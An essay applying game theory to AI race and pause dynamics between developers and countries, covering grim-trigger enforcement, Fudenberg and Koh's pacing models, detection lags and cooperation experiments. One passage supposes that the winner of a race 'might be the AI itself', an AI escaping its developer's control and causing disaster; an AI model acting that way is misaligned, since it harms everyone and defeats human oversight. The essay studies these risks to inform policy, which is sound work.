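A deal also needs enforcing. If the leader promises to pay the trailing bidder 45 cents after the auction ends, it will have no reason to pay once it has the dollar. If it pays first, the trailing bidder can take the money and raise anyway. An AI pause is even more fragile, because nobody claims the prize and the auction stays open. A trailing bidder that trusted the leader not to respond could win the whole dollar for another 10 cents. An agreement to stop therefore leaves both bidders in a prisoner's dilemma unless the leader can detect a raise and respond.

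### Can a racer take back its bid?

Developers bid with risk as well as money when they cut precautions to finish sooner. In a 2019 exchange on an AI alignment forum, one participant claimed that, without coordination, every team would race as fast as it could and abandon caution. Another replied with an example in which one team runs a 99% risk of disaster and its rival, which is slightly ahead, runs a 98% risk. If the first team commits to withdrawing, the rival no longer has to hurry and can reduce its risk to about 1%. The first participant conceded that AI racers, unlike bidders in a dollar auction, can de-escalate, but added that this leads to something like the game of chicken, because each would want to make the other de-escalate first.

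The concession is important because a developer can restore its precautions at any time before the disaster happens, whereas it can't recover money it has spent. The result resembles chicken. Suppose a team values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. If it races on and wins with a 99% risk of disaster, its expected payoff is 0.01. If it withdraws, its expected payoff is about 0.2, and if its rival withdraws instead, it is 0.99. Each team would rather withdraw than race to the end, but would do about five times better if the other withdrew.

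This way out depends on the rival slowing down once it can safely do so. With three or more teams, one withdrawal may not be enough, because the others would still be racing each other. With only two, dividing the prize could settle which one withdraws. If the winner shared enough of its gains to leave both teams with about 0.6 each, neither would have a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first.

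## Can the threat of a renewed race hold a pause together?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, developers have no reason to keep a promise to pause. But real developers can respond to each other over time, so the prospect of a renewed race could be enough to make each of them keep its promise.

### The grim trigger

Suppose two developers each choose between pausing and racing in every period, where a period is the time each needs to notice what the other has done and react. Each weights the next period relative to this one by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is low if the developer is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

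Now suppose both follow the grim trigger, which means pausing until someone races and then racing forever. If neither races, each gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the earlier worked example with a disaster cost of 2, T was 0.7, R was 0.6 and P was 0.21. If these are payoffs per period, δ must be at least 0.1/0.49, or about 0.20. A developer that cheats gains 0.1 once and then loses 0.39 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a developer would keep to the pause even if its rival took 15 years to respond, so impatience is not the main threat.

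Racing forever is a harsh response to what might be a misunderstanding, and a shorter punishment would be enough in this example. With δ = 0.9, the cheat would lose about 0.35 from a single period of renewed racing, more than the 0.1 it gained by cheating. The rivals could then return to the pause.

The threat also has to be believable. A developer that catches its rival cheating will resume only if it prefers racing to giving way, so P must exceed S. Gan (2026) works out when this is true for two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Resuming lets the cheated country compete for strategic control again, but it costs money and adds to the risk of disaster. In Gan's example, resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster if one country races and 40% if both do. If the risk when both race rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, the country would do better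 to wait, so its threat to resume would not be believable. A more dangerous race makes both sides value the pause more, but it can also make them less willing to carry out the threat that protects it.

The grim trigger illustrates a more general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player does better on average than it could guarantee by itself. That includes a lasting pause, but a permanent race is an equilibrium too, so repetition makes a pause possible without making it likely.

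### A pause with a known end

The threat fails if everyone knows which period will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that period, so both developers race. In the period before it, each expects the other to race next regardless, so it loses nothing by racing now. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier period, so the pause collapses at the start.

If the gain from cheating is a head start, countries have less to gain by breaking a pause as its expiry date approaches. A fixed date seems to invite cheating because the standard game assumes that cheating gains as much in the last period as in any other. In a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A country that cheated a month before the restart would get only a month's head start. In Gan's model, a follower two years into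 a pause would need almost six months to catch the leader, so it could not overtake the leader by cheating only in the final month.

People also don't reason backwards as thoroughly as the theory requires. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had students play 20 or 30 games of a known length. In eight-round games with a fairly small temptation to defect, cooperation in the first round rose with experience to nearly 90%. It collapsed only towards the end of each game, though this happened earlier as players gained experience. In four-round games with a larger temptation, even first-round cooperation declined.

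The unravelling may also stop. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For several days they defected earlier and earlier in the games, but this levelled off after about a week, and about 40% of them were "resilient cooperators". Governments would probably have only one long AI pause, so they would have less chance to learn to defect early. Their advisers, however, could work out the backward induction in advance.

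### When cheating ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more serious objection that beyond some level of capability, the leader's advantage would reinforce itself until everyone else had to give up. This would be an absorbing state, an outcome that ends the game for good. A developer that secretly crossed this threshold would never face punishment, unlike a country that used a nuclear weapon, which would face retaliation within minutes.

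The post adds that a pause can't last forever unless the yearly chance of someone reaching the threshold shrinks towards zero. With a constant 2% chance a year, a pause has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. This is correct, but the post is wrong to claim that it stops the grim trigger from working. The grim trigger can sustain cooperation if another period is likely enough, even if the game is certain to end eventually. If the game had a 2% chance of ending each year whatever the players did, a discount factor of 0.9 would in effect fall to 0.88, still far above the 0.20 needed for cooperation.

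The stronger part of the objection is in a footnote, which points out that the game would not end at random. A player would choose to end it and would collect the prize. To include this in the condition, let π be the probability that a cheat wins before its rival responds, and let W be the value of a permanent win per period. The cheat gets T in the first period. After that it gets W forever if it has won, or P forever if it hasn't. The pause holds if

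R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[πW + (1 − π)P]/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and W = 1, a lasting pause is worth 6, a permanent win 10 and a permanent race 2.1. The condition becomes

6 ≥ 0.7 + 0.9[10π + 2.1(1 − π)],

so the pause holds only if π is below about 0.48. More patience hardly helps, because a patient developer also cares more about a permanent win. Even as δ approaches 1, the limit rises only to 0.49. The value of winning matters much more.

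| Value of a permanent win per period (W) | The pause holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 5 | 8% |

The post assumes that winning would be astronomically valuable, so even a tiny chance of success would justify cheating. But one reader replied that the winner might be the AI itself, in which case the cheat would lose along with everyone else. The post's author accepted that this would turn the prize into a lottery. If the cheat's AI had a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a payoff of −2 in every later period, W would fall from 1 to 0.7. Above about a 14% chance, even a developer certain to finish first would do better to keep the pause.

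The post also argues against pausing when nobody knows the probabilities, using minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. The argument is that a developer that pauses may end up permanently subordinate to a rival, while one that cheats risks only a finite penalty if caught. This leaves out the disaster that cheating could cause. In the worked example, the worst regret from racing is 2.6, for causing a disaster when the rival had paused. The worst regret from pausing is 3, for letting a rival cause a disaster that one could have prevented by winning. The rule still favours racing, but only by 0.4 however bad a disaster would be, and it doesn't account for which mistake is more likely.

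Gan also assumes that a breach discovered too late can't be reversed, but finds that a 32% chance of discovering it in time is enough to deter it. In Gan's example, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breach and loses 1.5 from one discovered in time. The 32% threshold applies only to countries with roughly those payoffs. A country that valued winning more might cheat anyway, and would then have a 68% chance of succeeding.

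### Does a pause have to last forever?

Most proposals for a pause don't require it to be permanent. If the chance of a breakout is 2% a year, a pause has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a pause that would end once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, though another might begin soon afterwards. Tying the end to safety avoids setting a date in advance, although the players may see the end coming as the research nears completion.

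Ten years may not be enough, because according to the essay, the pauses and the small advances between them could plausibly take decades or more. If the risk of collapse is 2% a year, the arrangement has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, and at 5% a year it has a 60% chance of lasting ten.

The reply also assumes that safety research will make enough progress during the pause. In Gan's simulation, a year of this research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month joint pause and 7% after 24 months. A fourth year reduces it only from 2.3% to 1.5%, so a 2% chance of a breakout during that year could easily outweigh the benefit.

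Gan chose this rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgement about how much a safety regime would help, not to match measured progress. If safety researchers need to study more capable models than they have when the pause begins, they may learn much less. The result also holds only if the country that finishes first removes the danger from the other's AI. If the follower continues developing its own AI after the leader finishes, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%.

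Someone also has to recognise when the research has succeeded. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* doubts that anyone could verify this, and predicts that a longer pause would produce more disagreement about whether it was working. That would be a serious problem for a pause that ends only when the parties agree it is safe to continue.

The chance of a breakout is also unlikely to stay constant. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start would need only 5.7 months two years later. If the yearly chance of a breakout began at 2% and rose by one percentage point each year, a pause would have a 51% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 82% if the yearly chance stayed at 2%.

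Successful safety research could make cheating more tempting, because a safer race is both more attractive to start and less frightening as a punishment. Suppose research reduced the risk of disaster in the worked example from 10% to 2% for a lone racer, and from 15% to 3% for a joint race. T would rise to 0.94 and P to 0.52, so the discount factor needed to sustain the pause would rise from 0.20 to 0.81. With δ = 0.9 and W = 1, the pause would hold only if a cheater had less than about an 8% chance of winning before its rival responded, down from 48%. A pause might therefore be most fragile just before it was due to end, though by then its collapse would also do less harm.

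### How often people cooperate

Experimenters can test the theory of repeated games by setting a fixed chance that each round is followed by another. This chance plays the role of the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combines data from such experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Its working version covers 15 papers, 2,415 participants and over 157,000 choices.

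They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with moderate payoffs. In this game, cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least a third.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A greater chance of another round has little effect on cooperation in players' first game but a large effect by their fifteenth. This is not encouraging for AI developers, who would have no earlier pauses to learn from.

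Cooperation also depends on the payoffs. In one of their own experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to choose a strategy in advance. With a 75% chance of another round, 47% chose always to defect when the temptation to defect was large, compared with 12% when it was small. When the temptation was large but the chance of another round was 90%, 14% chose always to defect. Apart from always defecting, the most common strategies in the experiments were the grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Many people therefore punish defection, as the theory requires.

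Across all the experiments, 49% of participants cooperated at the start of the seventh game when the grim trigger could sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it couldn't. But meeting that condition wasn't enough to ensure cooperation. Where it was met, the rate ranged from 5% or less in some versions of the game to 87% in another.

One reason is that the condition takes for granted that the other player will cooperate, so it leaves out the sucker's payoff, S. A stricter test asks whether the grim trigger is the better choice against a player who is equally likely to follow it or always to defect. This requires

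δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the worked example, S is −0.02, which raises the required discount factor from 0.20 to 0.46. In the seventh game, 56% of participants cooperated when their game met this stricter condition, compared with 16% when it didn't. Even when the condition was met, cooperation was high only if it was still the better choice for someone who thought the other player would probably defect.

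Beliefs also help to explain why people facing the same payoffs behave differently. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) analysed the choices of 394 students who each played 25 games, with a 75% chance of another round after each round. Cooperation and constant defection were both equilibria in every version. The students chose strategies and reported what they expected others to choose. Two students might both always defect, one because she expected others to do the same and the other because she expected them to choose at random. In earlier work with the same data, Gill and Rosokha found that meeting a cooperative partner made people more optimistic and more cooperative. The survey found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a new game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

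None of these experiments allowed a player to win permanently by defecting. In the worked example, with δ = 0.9 and no such possibility, a developer should follow the grim trigger if it is more than about 6% sure that its rival will too. But suppose a developer racing against a paused rival has a 40% chance of winning permanently before the rival responds, and the loser then gets 0.2 per period. The pause is still an equilibrium, because 40% is below the limit of 48%, but each developer now has to be at least 32% sure that the other will follow the grim trigger. If the chance of winning is 45%, each has to be at least 56% sure.

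## When would two profit-seeking firms slow down without being told to?

In the repeated games above, developers choose once per period between pausing and racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms choose any speed in between and change it at any moment. The firms care only about their own profits, and no government or treaty restrains them. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms may still keep to a safe pace if running ahead of safety work is dangerous enough. But when the danger is in a middle range, the firms may race instead, and then neither can bring about the safe pace by slowing down alone.

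### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability grows at that speed, so a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has and can start again at any time. A safety threshold marks the most capable AI that people know how to handle safely, and it advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The two firms are pacing when both stay exactly at the threshold.

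The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard rate may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety. If both firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety catches up.

A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. This is all that the firms fear, since they don't count the harm to anyone else. Three numbers describe their profits:

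- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so both firms gain by advancing together.
- r is the discount rate, at which a firm marks down future profits. An impatient firm has a high r.

If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β. If both pace, it grows at g(α − β).

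Because the hazard may change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race starting from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as the actual race. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard is equal to it.

### Two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the first, both firms race whatever happens. In the second, which they call the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other pace on the threshold, or pause if they are slightly above it. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader does whatever gives it the highest payoff in the meantime. A strategy counts as an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it in any situation that might arise.

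The paper's main theorem divides the possibilities into three ranges. The middle column gives the cutoffs for an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

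Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − g of capability per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that growth back, so it loses only (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. In return, the firm avoids some hazard. Below the lower cutoff, the avoided hazard doesn't make up for the lost growth even if both firms slow down. Above the upper cutoff, it makes up for the loss even if the firm slows down alone.

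If the hazard is constant, joint pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] per unit of a firm's initial profit, or 1/2.5 in the example. Joint racing is worth 1/(r − α + β + hazard), or 1/(2 + hazard).

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so the game is Deadlock. No threat can sustain permanent pacing here, because a firm that races gets at least 0.435 whatever its rival does.

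But this race is dangerous: a hazard of 0.3 per unit of time gives a 95% chance of disaster within ten units. The firms accept it because, with r = 3, they value a profit one unit of time away at only 5% of the same profit today. Their preference for racing is therefore not evidence that the race is acceptable to anyone else.

### Why neither firm can end the race alone

At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if they are level on the threshold and only one slows to the safe pace, its rival still sets the frontier, so the danger is unchanged. The firm that slowed loses profit and gains no safety, and the value of its position is 0.270 instead of 0.370. Tan found the same cancellation.

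A firm with a small lead has more influence, because the frontier stops at the threshold if the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. The leader's position is worth 0.3396 if it paces until the follower catches up and both then race, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Pacing provides a short period of safety, but the leader loses its lead.

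The same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the follower began pacing once it had caught up. The two cases differ only in what the leader expects the follower to do, so the firms are in something like a stag hunt. An agreement could assure each firm that the other will pace, but an agreed pause might violate antitrust law, according to Lawfare.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival were certain to race on. A firm can therefore no longer credibly claim that it would race in every situation, and the racing strategy fails. The firms may still race, because slowing down removes no danger when they are level and each is certain that the other will race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms in the model see each other's progress only after a delay, a joint race remains a Nash equilibrium at any level of hazard.

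The pacing profile also depends on where the firms start. If they are already well above the threshold, they have to wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while the danger continues. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.07 units of time; otherwise, both would race on. They would get that far past the threshold after only 0.07 units of racing, so if firms plan to slow down once the danger is obvious, slowing down may no longer be profitable by then.

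Pacing isn't always the most profitable way to cooperate, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is between the two cutoffs, and r plus the hazard is less than α, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because r alone is greater than α. When firms do meet them, their most profitable agreement would still expose everyone to the risk of a disaster.

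### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. If one speeds up, the other can match it before falling behind, so neither gains by cheating. In practice, developers have unreleased models that their rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only once it is deployed, and it can earn profit or create danger only from that point.

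A firm that cheats can race for L units of time before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever. Between the two cutoffs, the firms keep pacing only if L is short enough.

The following calculation applies their formula to the example with a hazard of 0.7, but the numbers are not from their paper. Time starts when the cheat deploys its first extra capability.

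1. Until the rival's response reaches the market, the cheat's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5. After subtracting the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.7, its expected discounted profit shrinks at a rate of 2.2. This period is worth (1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2.
2. After that, both firms race, and the cheat's expected discounted profit shrinks at 2.7. Its lead multiplies its profit by e^(0.5L), so this period is worth e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.7L)/2.7, or e^(−2.2L)/2.7.
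3. Together, cheating is worth 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L).
4. Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, which gives L ≈ 0.197.

Pacing can therefore hold only if the lag is at most about 0.20 units of time. After a lag of that length, a cheat would have a lead of about 0.1 and would earn roughly 10% more profit than in an even race for as long as the race lasted. The same calculation gives the longest tolerable lag at other levels of hazard.

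| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

If the lag is longer than this, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, even if the prize and the danger stay the same. Anything that shortens the lag, such as an embedded evaluator, could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, the lag doesn't matter, because the risk a firm takes on by going past the threshold is at least as large as what it earns, even if its rival never responds.

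A unit of time in the model has no fixed length. If racing would double a firm's profits in a year against a rival that stood still, 0.20 units would be about seven months. But the firm would then value a dollar of profit next year at only about 35 cents, which is an extremely high discount rate. A more patient firm would tolerate a longer lag. If the discount rate r were 1.5 instead of 3, the limit would rise from 0.20 to 0.47 units.

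The lag might also matter less if unreleased models were dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. If a model could cause a disaster while still inside the company, a firm that cheated would run that risk before earning anything from the model, so it would have less to gain.

### Why faster safety work and patience help

The faster safety advances, the less growth firms give up by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing is then worth 0.455, more than the 0.435 from racing, so firms that could only race before can now pace.

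If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety work also makes the race itself less dangerous, because racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly. This opposes the effect on growth, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on growth is at least as strong if each further step beyond the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

Even so, faster safety work may not eliminate the race. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance beyond it, bringing g close to 1 removes most of what a firm loses by pacing, but also most of the danger of racing. With the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium however close g is to 1, as long as each unit of capability beyond the threshold adds no more than 4 to the hazard. Firms can more easily avoid a danger that appears abruptly at the threshold than one that builds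 up gradually.

In a race whose hazard keeps rising, patience matters because the worst danger comes late and patient firms give it more weight. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate to 1.5 would raise the effective hazard to about 1.26, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on patience, though the tolerable lag does.

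Danger may also make people less patient. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that higher existential risk makes people discount the future more and invest less in reducing the risk. If managers and investors react this way, a more dangerous race could lose some of its deterrent effect.

### If stopping is irreversible

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop, perhaps because they would have to rebuild their teams and infrastructure. In this model, both firms develop at full speed until they stop. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends as soon as both have stopped.

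At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Taken at face value, this is how a player in a stag hunt would answer.

Two firms that can see each other stop immediately will eventually stop racing, provided the danger grows high enough to stop a firm whose rival has already frozen. A firm that believes its rival will never advance again has the strongest reason to continue, because nobody would challenge its lead, but at some level of capability even that firm would stop. Once two equally capable firms reach that level, each knows that if it stops, the other will stop as soon as it sees this, so neither has reason to go further. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves fewer still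 racing, until the last has nothing to gain by continuing.

If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Each would rather stop second, so they can end up in a war of attrition, where both want the race to end but each waits for the other to stop. In an example with r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a constant hazard of 1, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually, but they may go past the point where they would have stopped with no delay.

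Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle. Suppose, in the same example, that the average delay is 2 units and each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, stopping at once is still possible, and the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit that shrinks as trust grows. These thresholds are low because a safe joint stop in this example is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If the gains from stopping were smaller, the firms would need more trust to stop.

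Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. At about 8% trust, the firms can stop together if the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would rather wait for news that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 units, stopping together becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly. Partly improving transparency could therefore make a pause harder to start when trust is low, even though shorter lags make pacing easier to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

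Stopping first is riskier when it can't be undone, because a firm that wrongly trusts its rival to stop too falls behind for good. But irreversibility also removes the temptation to resume, which is the main threat to a reversible pause. AI developers can usually restart, so *Racing to Ruin* is probably a better guide to how a pause might begin than to how it would last.

### More than two firms

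Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

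Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what one firm can do. In their model, if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they are under less pressure to sacrifice safety. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival that follows the racing strategy won't respond at all, and firms can be stuck in a race simply because each expects the other to continue.

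Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if one of two equal labs slows down slightly, the other does too. With three equal labs, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

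Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance would be 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would reduce the chance to 6%. These figures depend on an assumed level of danger and an assumed speed for the three-lab race, but they suggest that results for two firms understate the danger in an industry with five.

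### A threshold that nobody can see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms know exactly where the threshold is, so pacing is completely safe. Real developers would have to estimate it, and some danger would remain even if they paced honestly. Their choice would then depend on how much danger pacing removes. Suppose the hazard in the example is 0.7 if the firms race and 0.3 if they pace. Pacing removes 0.4, which is less than the lower cutoff of 0.5, so the firms would race, because racing is worth 0.370 and pacing 0.357. If pacing had been completely safe, they would have paced when the hazard from racing was 0.7.

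Firms could leave a margin for error by staying well below their best estimate of the threshold. If the margin had a fixed size, they would need to slow down only once to create it and could then advance at speed g again. But each would have to trust that the other was using a similar estimate, and a firm that thought the margin was too large might advance into part of it.

Better safety research may also do less good if no level of capability is completely safe, as in Gan's model. If each month of research produced 25% more safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed. But racing labs would respond by raising the share of their computing power they devote to advancing capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

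### Who pays for safety?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But much safety research is done inside AI companies, where it competes with capability research for staff and computing power. Its results also help rivals, so each firm has reason to let the other do it. If these pressures reduced g from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and firms facing a hazard of 0.7 could no longer sustain pacing.

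Racing can also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. It also makes evaluations less useful, because a warning that a system is becoming unsafe does little good if competition prevents the developer from stopping. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, these effects make the race more dangerous and so give firms more reason to avoid it. How fast the hazard rises determines whether that incentive outweighs the harm from underfunded safety work.

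Sharing capability research could change the incentives more directly. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk created by its own research. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But this assumes that every lab does publish. A lab that kept some work private would regain a reason to speed up, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published.

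### When development costs money

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms pay nothing to develop AI, so slowing down saves them no money. Including development costs makes pacing more attractive. Suppose racing at full speed costs a fixed share of a firm's profit and pacing at half speed costs half as much. At a hazard of 0.3, where the firms prefer to race if development is free, both would prefer joint pacing if racing cost more than about 15% of profit.

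The saving is smaller for a company that, like Anthropic, has already signed contracts it can't cancel.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms discount future profits faster than a joint race would increase them. If a race doubled both firms' profits every year, each firm would have to value a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Pacing doesn't require firms to be that impatient, since patience generally favours it. But the assumption makes the model hard to apply to years of very rapid growth. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been making losses, so the profits they would lose in a disaster are future profits, to which an impatient firm gives little weight.

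## Who has more reason to stop, the leader or the follower?

In most of the examples so far, the players were equals, so one set of payoffs described both. If one is ahead, the two have different payoffs and can be playing different games.

In the earlier example, the chance of disaster is 10% if one developer races and 15% if both do. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0.2 and a disaster −C. Suppose one developer leads and has an 80% chance of winning if both race or both pause. Either developer still wins if it races alone.

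| | Equal developers | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races against a paused rival if C is below | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Races against a racing rival if C is below | 6.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 |

The leader has little reason to break a joint pause, because it will probably win anyway, but it has a lot to lose by stopping while the follower races. The follower gains most by racing while the leader is paused. If the leader is racing, the follower adds danger by racing too, and has only a small chance of winning.

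At C = 4, two equal developers would be in a stag hunt, and a joint pause could hold. When one developer is ahead, the leader wants to match the follower's choice, while the follower wants to do the opposite of what the leader does, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

This depends on the follower being able to overtake a paused leader. If racing alone gave it only a 50% chance of winning, the follower would keep to a joint pause once C exceeded 1.8 instead of 5.4. A pause is therefore hardest to maintain when the follower is close enough to overtake the leader during it, as in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

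### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in an unequal race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a higher immediate reward. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the races lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

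Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

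As a benchmark, Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the expected payoffs if each player had to choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − p) and the safe player gets 5.4.

| Maximum risk (p) | Equilibria | Game |
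|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.515 | Both always unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma, or Deadlock below 0.13 |
| About 0.515 to 0.921 | Both always unsafe, or both always safe | Stag hunt |
| Above about 0.921 | Both always safe | Safety is dominant |

By this benchmark, the 60% and 90% groups were both in a stag hunt. For playing safe to be the better choice, a player in the 90% group needed to be only 3% sure that the other would play safe, compared with 68% in the 60% group. Yet players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. Players in the 10% group did so 64% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played.

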